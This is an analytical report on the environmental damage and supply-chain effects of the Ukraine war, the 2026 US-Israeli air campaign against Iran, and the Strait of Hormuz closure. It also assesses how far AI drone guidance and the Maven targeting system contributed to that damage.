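The longer-lasting danger may be the polluted silt left behind. The flood exposed 1,944 square kilometres of reservoir bed, where silt had collected industrial and farm pollution since the 1950s. The German-led team estimated that this silt contains 83,300 tonnes of heavy metals such as lead, cadmium and nickel, and that less than 1% of the sediment washed out when the reservoir drained. Shumilova (2025), in *Environmental effects of the Kakhovka Dam destruction by warfare in Ukraine*, called the contamination a "largely overlooked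 long-term threat" to the river and the sea. Fighting prevented a full survey, so the estimate is based on sediment samples from before the disaster and satellite images from after it. It is still unknown how much of the metal will reach people or wildlife. That depends on how much silt later floods and rain wash into the river, and on how much metal the new plants take up.

Plants returned quickly. The reservoir drained just as willows and poplars were shedding seed, and within three months young vegetation covered about 18% of the bed. The team expected the floodplain to recover 80% of the vegetation of an undammed river within five years. But *Key features of applying unsupervised classification for monitoring spatiotemporal dynamics* describes the collapse of a system of floodplain ponds on Khortytsia, a large island upstream. The remaining ponds overheat in summer and dry out, which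 kills many of their plants and animals.

The flood also threatened to cause a worse disaster at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, which had drawn its cooling water from the reservoir. Its reactors had already stopped generating power and needed much less water, so a separate cooling pond and newly drilled wells were enough.

### Farmland and the grain shock

The dam's reservoir had also supplied irrigation canals across the dry south. IWM's *Documenting Environmental Changes Caused by the Destruction of the Kakhovka Reservoir* reports that the irrigation works are destroyed and that most of the irrigated land is either mined or contaminated with toxic substances, but it attributes the fall in southern Ukraine's farm output mainly to the occupation. In 2025 the government said that about 137,000 square kilometres, nearly a quarter of Ukraine, might contain mines or unexploded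 shells. The figure includes forest and other land as well as fields, and surveyors usually find that much of a suspected area is clear.

The loss of exports affected far more people than the loss of land. Before the invasion, Ukraine sold about 10% of the wheat traded worldwide, roughly 15% of the maize and nearly half of the sunflower oil. It shipped five to six million tonnes of grain a month, about 90% of it through Black Sea ports. Russian warships and sea mines closed those ports in February 2022, and exports fell to roughly a million tonnes a month that spring.

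The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) food price index, in which 100 is the average for 2014 to 2016, reached about 160 in March 2022, the highest since the series began in 1990. But it had already passed 140 in February, after the pandemic, poor harvests and expensive energy pushed prices up. The invasion added about an eighth to the February level. By August the index had fallen below that level, and by December it was slightly lower than a year earlier.

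Prices fell partly because Ukraine found other ways to export its grain. Trains, lorries and Danube barges took some of it through the European Union. In July 2022 the UN and Turkey brokered a deal to reopen three ports, and ships carried out nearly 33 million tonnes before Russia left a year later. Ukraine then opened its own shipping lane along the coasts of Romania and Bulgaria, and by early 2024 its exports were close to their pre-war level. Supply from other countries also helped, as Russia exported a record amount of wheat in the 2022–23 season and Australia had a record crop.

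In March 2022 the FAO modelled an increase of 8 to 13 million in the number of undernourished people. UN agencies later estimated that about 735 million people were undernourished in 2022, roughly as many as the year before. Hunger rose in western Asia, the Caribbean and every part of Africa, but fell in much of Asia and Latin America. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out an increase as large as the FAO modelled.

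Somalia was among the countries worst placed to cope, because it had bought most of its wheat from Russia and Ukraine and was in a severe drought. Researchers later estimated that 43,000 more people than usual died there in 2022. Drought was the main cause, and nobody has worked out how many of those people would have lived if food and aid had been cheaper. Worldwide, the supply-chain disruption was serious but eased within months. Fertiliser also became much more expensive in 2022, and again when the Strait of Hormuz closed in 2026.

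### What AI does in the war

The most common use of AI is to guide a drone over the last stretch of its flight. An ordinary attack drone sends video to a pilot by radio, and jamming can break the link just before the drone hits. With machine vision, the pilot picks a target on the screen, and software tracks it and steers the drone towards it even if the signal fails. *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) puts this stage at the final several hundred metres. Such a drone is not a fully autonomous weapon, because a person chooses the target.

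Other software finds targets in battlefield video. *Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a program that detects 70% of the enemy equipment in such video, taking 2.2 seconds per item. The ministry reports that its forces use more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision, that more than 200 Ukrainian companies make drones with AI, and that it wants the technology on every drone at the front. These figures don't measure the share of drones or strikes that rely on AI today.

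*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that short-range drones got AI targeting on a large scale in roughly 2025, and larger fixed-wing drones in roughly 2026. Since spring 2026, the larger drones have been hitting Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. Ukraine makes millions of the short-range drones each year and tens of thousands of the larger ones.

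Counting every drone would overstate AI's role. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said that drones carry out 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). But many of those drones don't need AI to get past jamming. Some trail a thin fibre-optic cable that carries the pilot's commands, so there is no radio signal to block. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the share of drones with a cable in Ukraine's National Guard has risen from about a fifth to 70%.

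Russia has similar technology. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes a light Russian attack drone with automatic homing that went into serial production in May 2025. In September 2026 an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said Russia had overtaken Ukraine in AI drones, according to the Russian outlet BFM.ru (2026).

Neither Ukraine nor Russia has let software run whole missions. A National Guard programmer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* called the current stage "task-level autonomy", meaning that software handles only tracking, navigation or homing. Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

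### Whether the damage can be traced to AI

AI had no known part in the largest losses. Explosives broke the Kakhovka dam and the Nord Stream pipelines, and ships and mines closed the ports. Ukraine used missiles and explosive drone boats, with most of the boats steered by remote control, to push Russia's fleet away from the western Black Sea. This let Ukraine reopen the sea route with its own shipping lane.

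Strikes on oil refineries are the best candidate for damage linked to AI. Ukraine carried out more than 140 attacks on refineries and oil depots in the war's fourth year, 50% more than the year before. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War told NPR that Ukraine could launch hundreds of long-range drones into Russia almost daily (Michigan Public, 2026). Some of these drones navigate by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images, then recognise the target and steer the final approach, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). This helps where Russia jams or fakes satellite navigation signals.

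However, refineries are large and their locations are known, so a drone with working navigation can reach one without AI. Ukraine hit dozens of oil sites in the first two years of the war. CNN reported in April 2024 that some of the drones attacking refineries already had machine vision, so the start of the campaign can't serve as a clean baseline without AI. It is reasonable to think that AI has increased the damage, but the evidence doesn't show by how much. That would require comparing hit rates for similar drones with and without the software, against similar defences.

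In the war's first three years, attacks by both sides on oil depots and refineries burned about 490,000 tonnes of fuel and caused 1.9 million tonnes of emissions, according to de Klerk and colleagues. Even if AI caused every one of those fires, it would account for less than 1% of the war's emissions over that period. Kuwait's wells burned more than 490,000 tonnes of oil in a single day in 1991. At the highest soot rate that aircraft measured over burning pools of oil in Kuwait, three years of the Ukraine war's depot and refinery fires would have produced only about 0.014 Tg of soot, most of which would have stayed in the lower atmosphere. The strikes have had more effect on fuel supply. Russia restricted petrol exports in 2025 as drivers in several regions faced shortages.

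Russia's attacks on the electricity system have done more harm to civilians. In the winter of 2022–23, Russia fired 1,200 missiles and drones at energy sites and damaged 43% of Ukraine's high-voltage facilities. Most of them flew to coordinates set before launch. Power stations and substations don't move, so Russia didn't need AI to find them. Its hackers hadn't needed AI either when they cut off electricity to parts of Ukraine in 2015. The attacks grew heavier in early 2026, when temperatures fell below −20°C and long blackouts forced people to rely on generators. Better guidance may have made some recent strikes more accurate, but the campaign was already devastating without it.

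At the front, drones have changed the sources of emissions more than the total. Between the second and third years, emissions from ammunition fell by about 0.4 million tonnes as drones replaced some artillery fire, while emissions from replacing lost vehicles and weapons rose by about the same amount because drones destroyed more of them. Both changes are very small compared with the 28.5 million tonnes from fuel in the third year, and they reflect all drones, with or without AI. Drones that attack vehicles far behind the front could also let more forest burn by making it too dangerous to send fire engines, though nobody has yet measured this.

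AI could affect the war's environmental damage most by changing how long the war lasts. Another year at the recent rate would add about 75 million tonnes of emissions, nearly forty times as much as came from all the oil sites burned in the first three years. AI-guided drones may have prolonged the war if they have helped keep either army from breaking through, but they could shorten it if they cut Russia's supply lines badly enough to force a settlement.

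## The 2026 air campaign against Iran: AI targeting and environmental damage

In Ukraine, AI mostly steers individual drones towards targets that people have chosen. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, it also helped US headquarters staff choose targets. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in under six weeks. Oil depots burned in and around Tehran, and oil slicks spread in the Gulf. It is hard to determine how much the targeting software contributed to this damage.

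### How the Maven Smart System works

The main US software was the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system from the American company Palantir. It grew out of a project the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone video for militants' hideouts. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes a much broader system that now covers most of the work between spotting a target and attacking it.

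Maven takes in radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other intelligence. Machine-learning models label the objects they detect and give each label a confidence score, according to Vision of Humanity, a website run by the think tank Institute for Economics and Peace. The software then combines everything into a single live picture of the battlefield. Commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems for the same information.

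From this picture, officers can call up lists of a particular kind of target, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and the software ranks them by strategic importance. Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, helps planners sort the intelligence and puts reports into plain language. (The US government blacklisted Anthropic in the first week of the war because it would not allow the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Agencies had six months to stop using it.)

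For each target, Maven proposes a strike plan that names the best-placed unit, the direction of attack and the munitions. An officer reviews the plan and either authorises the strike or passes it up for approval. After the attack, the software goes through the damage reports and produces new target lists within minutes.

Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British think tank, warns that the officer's approval could become a formality if people get used to trusting the software.

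### How fast the campaign was

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. On 8 April the White House put the total after 38 days at more than 13,000, which averages about 340 a day. Its count included over 2,000 command posts and similar sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. It did not include Israel's strikes.

Earlier campaigns are hard to compare because air forces count in different ways. The US Air Force counted aim points in its summary of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, while Israel's figures for Gaza are counts of targets. A target can be anything from one radar to a whole airbase, and it can contain many aim points, which are the exact spots that weapons should hit.

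| Campaign | Struck | Days | Average per day | Did AI help choose targets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 19,900 aim points | 30 | 660 | No |
| Gaza, 2014 | 5,000–6,000 targets | 51 | 110 | No |
| Gaza, first weeks of the 2023 war | 15,000 targets | 35 | 430 | Yes |
| Iran, 2026 (US strikes only) | 13,000 targets | 38 | 340 | Yes |

The 2003 figures show that an air force could hit hundreds of points a day without AI. But strikes on about 15,600 of those points supported ground troops, and pilots and soldiers found many of them on the battlefield. Only about 4,300, or 140 a day, were the kind of target that headquarters staff mostly choose in an air campaign like the one against Iran. By that rough comparison, US staff more than doubled their output between 2003 and 2026.

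Not all of the increase came from software. A plane with guided bombs can hit several targets in one flight, and nearly a third of the munitions dropped in 2003 were unguided. Israel's rate in Gaza also rose about fourfold between 2014 and 2023, but its army reportedly accepted more civilian deaths per strike in 2023, which made more targets available.

AI may have changed the number of staff needed for targeting more than the number of strikes. In a US exercise, 20 soldiers using Maven handled a targeting workload that had taken 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq, according to Vision of Humanity. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) says the campaign's fast start also depended on skilled people and decades of investment. A country that bought the same software without that expertise and investment would probably get much less out of it.

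### The oil fires in Tehran

The Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), a British non-profit, has kept the most detailed public record of the damage. It looks for incidents that have caused or could cause serious pollution, mainly by checking social media and news reports against satellite images. CEOBS's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists more than 300 such incidents by 10 March, and The National (2026) reported a total of more than 400 two weeks later. The incidents were most often at military sites, which can leak fuel, heavy metals, explosives and, at some missile bases, highly toxic propellants.

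These counts are certainly too low. CEOBS's director, Doug Weir, told DW that the first 300 incidents were "just the tip of the iceberg", because the United States had already claimed to have hit 5,000 sites. Iran's internet blackout kept many incidents off social media, and satellite companies delayed the release of images. The counts therefore can't show whether the damage per strike rose or fell during the campaign.

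The best-documented incident began on the night of 7 March, when Israel attacked around 30 oil facilities across Iran. According to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), satellite images and videos confirm strikes on four depots in and near Tehran. Three days later only one of the fires appeared to be out, and smoke was still rising from another depot on 17 March. The provincial governor said the strike on a depot in Karaj, west of the capital, killed at least six people.

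CEOBS's *Black rain* explains why the smoke was so harmful there. At first the fires were hot enough to push most of it above the boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, which is about 1 to 1.5 kilometres deep over Tehran on a spring day. Wind carried that smoke away. As the fires weakened, the smoke stayed in the boundary layer, where the mountains around the city trap air. The layer shrinks to a few hundred metres at night, which concentrated the pollution.

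Then it rained. United Nations University's *Iran's Black Rain and the Health Shadow of Oil Wars* describes how raindrops formed around soot particles and collected more pollution as they fell. People found soot on cars, plants and cats. The rain was reportedly acidic, probably because of sulphur in the smoke. Residents had coughs, chest pain and sore eyes, and one woman's lungs still hurt more than a week after she walked a few steps outside.

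The smoke also travelled well beyond the city. A man about 70 miles north of Tehran reported soot on his newly washed car. CEOBS used a simple wind model to follow smoke from above the boundary layer and found that it might reach Siberia's Altai mountains, where soot can make glaciers melt faster. Nobody has confirmed that any soot landed there.

Even so, there was far too little smoke to dim the sun worldwide. Bigger, Neimark and Otu-Larbi (2026), in *Two weeks of war in Iran unleashed more carbon pollution than Iceland*, estimated that attacks on storage sites and tankers across the region destroyed 2.5 to 5.9 million barrels of oil in the first two weeks. Kuwait's wells burned about that much in a day. Even at the highest soot rate from Kuwait's pool fires, 5.9 million barrels would have produced only about 0.02 Tg of soot, less than 1/200 of the soot from the smallest nuclear war in the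 maize study. The early plumes broke through a layer of air about 1.5 kilometres deep, but the stratosphere over Tehran starts more than 10 kilometres up.

Kuwait's oil fires in 1991 had no detectable effect on the global climate, and Arab News' *How strikes on Gulf energy infrastructure risk triggering environmental disaster* quotes Weir of CEOBS as saying they were "on a far greater scale" than those of 2026. This is a reason to doubt CEOBS's suggestion that many more oil fires could together have an appreciable effect on the climate.

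The health effects are much less certain, because there are no published measurements of what people in Tehran breathed. A World Health Organization spokesman said he had not seen any from the Iranian authorities. Hans Peter Arp, an environmental chemist, told Human Rights Watch that pollutants could threaten the city's soil and groundwater for decades. This is a reasonable concern given what burning fuel releases, but it remains a projection until someone can take samples. The UN Environment Programme's *Statement on environmental damage arising from the conflict in the Middle East* (2026) also warned that metals and explosives from munitions might contaminate the environment, but said that testing was not yet possible.

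### Spills, drinking water and nuclear sites

Satellites gave a better view of the sea. Scott's *Oil spills spiked in the Persian Gulf during the Iran war* describes a University of South Florida study which found that oil slicks in the Gulf covered about four times as much area in March 2026 as a year earlier. Some of the oil leaked from ships trapped by the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. More came from sunken vessels and oil installations, and the fighting made cleanup hard. By 10 March the United States may already have damaged or sunk more than 43 Iranian naval vessels. One of them left a 20-kilometre slick off Sri Lanka, thousands of kilometres from the Gulf.

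Two of the worst spills became known months later, in August. United Nations University's *Satellite Observations Reveal Extent of Major Oil Slicks Near Iran and Oman* (2026) reported a slick of about 100 square kilometres near the Iranian island of Qeshm, close to the largest mangrove forest on the Gulf's shores. At least part of it probably came from the *Minoan Pioneer*, a cargo ship damaged on 3 August, apparently by an Iranian attack. The other slick, off southern Oman, covered about 300 square kilometres on 7 August and later grew to 400.

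The Omani slick came from the *Caroline Bezengi*, a tanker carrying about 800,000 barrels of Russian crude. According to The National's *Iran war's final victim could be the Gulf's fragile environment* (2026), the ship had an unexplained explosion in June, ran aground, and was in danger of breaking up by mid-August. The oil had spread more than 200 kilometres along a coast with turtles, corals and rare humpback whales. If the tanker lost its whole cargo, the spill would still be less than a seventh the size of the 1991 Gulf spill, based on an estimate of 250 million gallons for the 1991 spill.

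Losing drinking water could harm far more people. About 450 desalination plants, which turn seawater into fresh water, supply around 100 million people in the Gulf region. Apart from Saudi Arabia, the Gulf states get 86% to 100% of their household water this way. In March Iran accused the United States of attacking a plant on Qeshm that served 30 villages, and Bahrain accused Iran of damaging one the next day. Iran hit power and water plants in Kuwait in July. Oil slicks and power cuts can also shut down desalination plants.

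So far the known water losses are local, but a sustained campaign against desalination plants could leave whole cities without enough water. Iran is less exposed to their loss because it relies mostly on rivers, rain and groundwater, but it was already short of water. Yerkes (2026), in *The Iran War's Climate, Environmental, and Human Security Fallout*, notes that the country had been in drought for more than five years when the war began.

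Attacks on nuclear sites have also been worrying, but none is known to have caused a major release of radioactive material. On 2 March a strike damaged the entrance buildings of Iran's underground uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, but the International Atomic Energy Agency expected no radiation to escape. There have also been strikes at or near the Bushehr reactor in Iran and the Barakah nuclear power plant in Abu Dhabi. An operating reactor is more dangerous than an enrichment plant because its fuel is highly radioactive and needs constant cooling. An attack that cuts off its electricity can cause an accident even if the reactor is intact.

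### The emissions

Bigger and colleagues estimated that the first two weeks of the war caused emissions of 5.05 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, using methods based partly on the work in Ukraine. Damaged and destroyed buildings accounted for 2.4 million tonnes, burned or spilled fuel for 1.9 million and fuel for military operations for 0.5 million. Lost equipment and munitions made up the rest.

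The largest item, replacing damaged buildings, is also the easiest to question. Iran's Red Crescent reported damage to about 20,000 homes, shops, clinics and schools. Bigger and colleagues assume that each one will have to be completely replaced, at an average of 300 square metres. That average, which they call conservative, is large for a city flat, and many of the buildings may need only repairs. If the average were 100 square metres, the total would fall to about 3.4 million tonnes. The munitions estimate looks too low. Multiplying the weight by the emission factor they give produces about 107,000 tonnes, not the 55,000 they list, though the difference hardly affects the total.

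The fuel figure depends on what would have happened without the strikes. CEOBS points out that someone would eventually have burned the oil. Its loss adds to emissions only to the extent that Iran and its neighbours produce more oil to replace it.

World emissions in June 2026 were 4.9 billion tonnes, according to Climate TRACE (2026), so even the full 5.05 million tonnes equals about 45 minutes of emissions at that rate. Early in the war, daily emissions were higher than in Ukraine, at about 360,000 tonnes compared with roughly 205,000 in the fourth year of that war, but Ukraine's total after four years is about 60 times as large. Emissions in Iran have continued since March, and a full count would have to include attacks on gas production, such as Israel's strike on the South Pars gas field on 19 March. Iran's president said in November that attacks on a major gas field had released about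 500,000 tonnes of carbon, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran president accuses US, Israel of causing environmental damage during war* (2026), but he has an obvious incentive to give a high figure.

### Whether faster target lists did more damage

There is a plausible argument that they did. If US forces had bombs to spare, a longer target list meant more strikes, some of which would start fires or spill chemicals. The US count includes 1,450 industrial targets. CEOBS's *Iran War* (2026) reports signs that, by late March, US and Israeli strikes were spreading to more civilian and industrial sites, including metal plants.

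Speed also leaves less time to notice what is near a target. On the first day of the war, a US missile apparently hit a girls' school in Minab and killed at least 156 people. A preliminary US inquiry found that intelligence maps still showed the site as part of a military base, which it had once been. Officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that other reports blamed excessive reliance on AI. Either way, software that uses an old map can quickly repeat the map's errors, and a map that omits a school could just as easily omit a chemical store.

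In principle, software could also warn planners about such places, but Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that protect civilians, "so they don't get them". In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early US use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians.

But AI is a poor explanation for the worst known environmental damage in this war. Israel, not the United States, bombed the Tehran depots, and US officials questioned the scale of the attack. Israel's own AI targeting systems may have helped plan the raid, but Israel didn't need them to find the depots. The Shahran depot dates from the mid-1970s, and Israel had already bombed it and the Shahr-e Rey depot in June 2025. At sea, Iran could attack a slow cargo ship in a narrow strait without AI. The cause of the *Caroline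 Bezengi* explosion is unknown.

The US campaign probably also had limits that faster planning couldn't remove. In its exercises with Maven, the US military set a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. At that rate, staff could have approved 13,000 targets in 13 hours, but US forces took 38 days to strike them, an average of 14 an hour. One strike may need many decisions, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that something other than decision speed slowed the campaign.

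Aircraft and munitions are the obvious candidates. Bigger and colleagues assumed 1.5 munitions per target and up to four bombs per fighter. On those assumptions, the 13,000 targets took about 19,500 munitions, and hitting twice as many targets would have required another 19,500 munitions and nearly 5,000 more flights. During the invasion of Iraq, the US-led coalition used about 1,800 aircraft to drop about 29,200 munitions in 30 days without AI targeting.

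The US also began to run short of targets. By July the head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, had told Washington that the target list was "mostly exhausted", according to sources that O'Connor cites from the news site Axios. If the number of worthwhile targets limits the damage, faster software mainly causes the same damage sooner.

How much faster targeting added to the number of targets hit depends on when the bombing would otherwise have stopped. As a rough calculation, at the 2003 rate of 140 planned targets a day, staff would have needed 93 days to get through 13,000. If the US had stopped for good after 38 days, they would have reached only about 5,300, so the faster pace would account for the other 7,700. If the US had kept bombing until the end of May, slower staff would have reached the same total. These numbers are only illustrative, because the 2003 rate comes from a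 different war with different weapons. The war has lasted far longer than 93 days, so slower planners might have had time to catch up, but nobody knows whether they would have had permission to keep going.

Even if the target list was exhausted, AI may have increased the total, because Maven may have found targets that human staff would have missed. Commanders who run out of targets may also be tempted to attack things they had previously left alone. In the Korean War, after destroying most of the North's towns and military sites, US bombers attacked irrigation dams in 1953 and flooded rice fields. That happened without AI, but faster software could bring commanders to the same choice earlier.

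For some kinds of harm, the rate matters even if the total stays the same. Four depots burning at once in a basin with little wind will cause higher smoke concentrations than four fires spread over a year, and will leave fewer firefighters for each fire. The total matters more for metals in groundwater and oil in mangrove mud, which build up over time.

The fast start did not bring a quick end to the war. Iran was still attacking US forces and tankers in November, and some of the worst known spills came months after the first 38 days. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". If so, confidence in AI may have helped cause the war. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised an "AI-first" military in January, just over a month before the attack, but that doesn't show that AI influenced the decision to go to war.

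## The closure of the Strait of Hormuz: a real test of world supply chains

The war against Iran has done far more harm to trade than to the atmosphere. The Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Before the war, ships carried about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas (LNG) through it, and energy planners had long considered its closure close to the worst thing that could happen to the oil market. Normal shipping stopped on 28 February 2026 and has hardly resumed. So far the closure has severely disrupted supply chains without causing a collapse, but some of the things that prevented one are running out.

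### How the closure unfolded

Tanker traffic fell sharply within days of the first US and Israeli strikes. From March to May, an average of 2.7 million barrels of oil a day passed through the strait, down from about 20 million, according to *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026) by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises a group of mostly rich, oil-importing countries. In early April the main North Sea oil price reached a record $144 a barrel, more than twice its pre-war level.

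In mid-June the United States and Iran agreed a deal to reopen the strait. Shipowners were already working out the cost of Iran's planned charges for passage, according to Morgan (2026) in *Hormuz Is Reopening. Shipping's Old Playbook Isn't*. The deal seemed to work for a few weeks. Ships in the Middle East were loading 20 million barrels a day at the start of July, but this fell to 12 million later in the month, according to Baird Maritime's *Global oil supply to drop four per cent this year, IEA says*.

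On 14 July President Trump reimposed a naval blockade on all Iranian ports, as Tan (2026) reported in *Iran-linked vessels pass through Hormuz ahead of US blockade*. The ceasefire broke down, and Iran resumed attacking ships it accused of trying to pass without its permission. By 14 August traffic had nearly stopped, according to Saul, Stewart and Ali (2026) in *Hormuz traffic slows further after US threatens more economic pressure on Iran*. Tankers were attacked nine times in the week to 5 October, more than in any earlier week of the war. In December Iran was still attacking ships near the strait almost daily with missiles and drones, Soon, Stapczynski and Longley (2026) reported in *Rising Attacks Outside Strait of Hormuz Pressure Gulf Oil and Gas*.

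The Strait of Hormuz is dangerous and expensive to use, but ship counts make its closure look more complete than it is. Many tankers now switch off the transponders that broadcast their position, so the counts miss them. EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) put visible traffic at the start of December at 6% of the pre-war average of 138 ships a day, or about eight. Strategic Energy Map's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026), a tracking page, reports that satellite tracking in early October found 99% fewer tankers than normal, while the data firm Kpler estimated that crude exports through the strait were only about 40% below their pre-war level.

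### What stops the ships

Insurance was one of the first obstacles. Insurers withdrew war-risk cover soon after the fighting began, according to Processing Magazine's *Fertilizer markets shift from price to supply access after Hormuz disruption*. Shipowners buy this cover separately, and insurers can usually cancel it at a few days' notice. Banks and charterers generally insist on it, so attacks on a few ships can keep hundreds in port. According to Argus Media, the IEA said in March that insurance and physical protection were key to getting oil moving again.

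Iran's missiles and drones are the main physical threat. Iran also demands permits and fees for passage, and the US blockade cuts off trade with Iranian ports. Most of the tankers that still sail have a naval escort or work as shuttles, carrying oil a short way out of the Gulf and pumping it into other tankers. This ties up so many ships that the cost of hiring a very large tanker from the Gulf to Asia reached almost $1.4 million a day in October. Such a ship carries about two million barrels, so a 40-day round trip at that rate would add about $28 a barrel.

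There is no good public evidence that AI plays any part in the closure. Tankers are large and slow, and the shipping lanes run close to Iran's coast. Anti-ship missiles have used radar to home on their targets since the 1960s, and in 1988 an Iranian mine of a 1908 design nearly sank a US frigate in the Gulf. Machine vision might help a drone hit a moving ship despite jamming, as it helps drones hit vehicles in Ukraine, but nobody has shown that Iran uses it or needs it.

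Iran and Iraq attacked more than 400 ships during their war in the 1980s, but the strait stayed open. Iran now has many more missiles and drones, with longer range and better accuracy, which may help explain why the strait closed this time. But Iran also has less reason to keep the strait open. In the 1980s it needed the strait to sell its own oil, whereas the US blockade now stops much of that trade anyway. Neither change depends on AI, so AI probably contributed to the closure only if it helped cause or prolong the war.

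### How much oil and gas the world lost

By 19 November the world market had lost 2.8 billion barrels of oil and 60 billion cubic metres of gas, according to IEA figures that the Russian state outlet Sputnik published in *Global Market Lost 2.8Bln Barrels of Oil Due to Middle East Crisis* (2026). The oil loss averages 10.6 million barrels a day over the 264 days since the war began. That is about 10% of the 104 million barrels a day that the IEA forecast in May for world demand in 2026, as reported in *Strait of Hormuz crisis triggering record contraction of global oil inventories*.

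People usually compare the closure with the two oil shocks of the 1970s. In October 1973 Arab producers cut output and stopped selling oil to the United States and some other supporters of Israel. The second shock began in late 1978, when strikes during Iran's revolution shut down most of the country's oil industry. Fatih Birol, the head of the IEA, told Fortune (2026) that the world lost 5 million barrels a day in each shock. World demand was much smaller then, so the losses in the 1970s are closer to the loss from the closure when measured as a share of demand than in barrels.

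| Oil shock | Barrels lost per day | Share of world demand | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–74 | 5 million | about 9% | about 6 months |
| 1978–79 | 5 million | about 8% | about 6 months |
| 2026, at its peak | 14 million | about 13% | – |
| 2026, average to 19 November | 10.6 million | about 10% | almost 9 months, and continuing |

Measured this way, the average loss in 2026 is only slightly worse than in 1973, but it has lasted longer. The 1973 loss, at 5 million barrels a day for six months, was about 900 million barrels, a third of the loss by November 2026. In June the IEA put the 2026 loss at 1.3 billion barrels, so if it has kept the same method, more than half of the loss came after the deal that was supposed to end it.

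The figures for recent months are harder to reconcile. The data firm Vortexa estimated that the Gulf countries other than Iran exported 81% as much oil in September as before the war, which suggests a much smaller loss than 10 million barrels a day. Producers may have been selling oil they had stored earlier in the year, which would raise exports without raising output.

The 2.8 billion barrels are also a gross figure, because other producers pumped more and many countries used their stocks to make up for part of it. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering, the IEA expected in September that world oil supply would fall by 4.3 million barrels a day in 2026, or about 4%.

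The gas loss is about 2% of what the world burned over the same period, but roughly 15% of the LNG trade. It is smaller than the 75 billion cubic metres that Birol attributes to the war in Ukraine, so the claim that this is the largest energy shock in history depends mainly on the loss of oil. But gas is harder to reroute than oil. Qatar, one of the world's biggest LNG exporters, can ship its LNG only through the strait, and few Asian importers can store months' worth of gas.

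### What filled the gap in oil

The closure came at a lucky time for oil importers. Supply had exceeded demand for a year, and the IEA had expected a surplus of 3.7 million barrels a day in 2026. The world had 8.2 billion barrels in storage. China had bought so much that it could cut its crude imports by 40%, or 4.6 million barrels a day, between February and May, which left more for other importers.

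Within two weeks of the start of the war, IEA members agreed to release 400 million barrels from emergency stocks, the largest release ever. Importing countries founded the IEA in response to the 1973 oil shock and promised to keep these reserves. By May the release was adding 2.5 million barrels a day to the market. World inventories, including commercial stocks, fell by an average of 3.8 million barrels a day in the first months of the war.

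Two pipelines carried some Gulf oil around the strait. Saudi Arabia piped more of its crude across the country to Yanbu on the Red Sea, where exports rose from 2 million to more than 5 million barrels a day. The United Arab Emirates has a pipeline that can carry 1.8 million barrels a day to Fujairah, a port outside the strait. It also sent tankers through the strait along Oman's coast with their transponders off, and by early June it was exporting almost 85% as much oil as before the war. The United States raised its exports of crude and refined products to a record 13.1 million barrels a day in May, nearly a quarter more than a year earlier.

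Refiners adjusted too. Europe had bought most of its imported jet fuel from the Middle East, so the closure raised fears of shortages in the summer travel season. European refineries turned a record share of their crude into jet fuel, US refineries produced record amounts, and West African exports nearly doubled, mostly because of one huge refinery in Nigeria.

The rest of the adjustment came from people and firms using less oil. In June the IEA estimated that demand in the second quarter was almost 5 million barrels a day lower than a year before. Some of that drop was painless, such as a factory switching to another fuel, but it also includes families that can no longer afford cooking gas.

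The closure may have cut emissions by lowering demand for oil. The IEA's June forecast for oil use in 2026 was nearly 2 million barrels a day lower than its forecast before the war. Burning that much oil for a year would release about 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, close to the total emissions from four years of war in Ukraine. The actual saving must be smaller, because the petrochemical industry accounts for a lot of the lost demand and turns much of its oil into plastics instead of burning it. Some power stations will also have burned coal in place of the missing gas. The longer-term saving could be larger. Evans (2026) reports in Carbon Brief that the IEA says the shock is "turbocharging" the switch to electricity.

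### Fertiliser, sulphur and helium

The Gulf also exports several goods made from oil and gas, and farmers depend on two of them. The first is nitrogen fertiliser. Factories use natural gas to make ammonia and turn most of it into urea, a solid that farmers spread on their fields. Gas is cheap in the Gulf, which supplied nearly a third of the urea traded worldwide before the war. The closure also raised costs for factories outside the Gulf, which had to pay more for gas.

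The other is sulphur, which refineries and gas plants remove from the fuel they process. Fertiliser makers turn it into sulphuric acid, which they use to convert phosphate rock into a form plants can absorb. The region normally supplies 40–45% of the world's sulphur exports, and Saudi Arabia about 20% of its phosphate, according to the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI).

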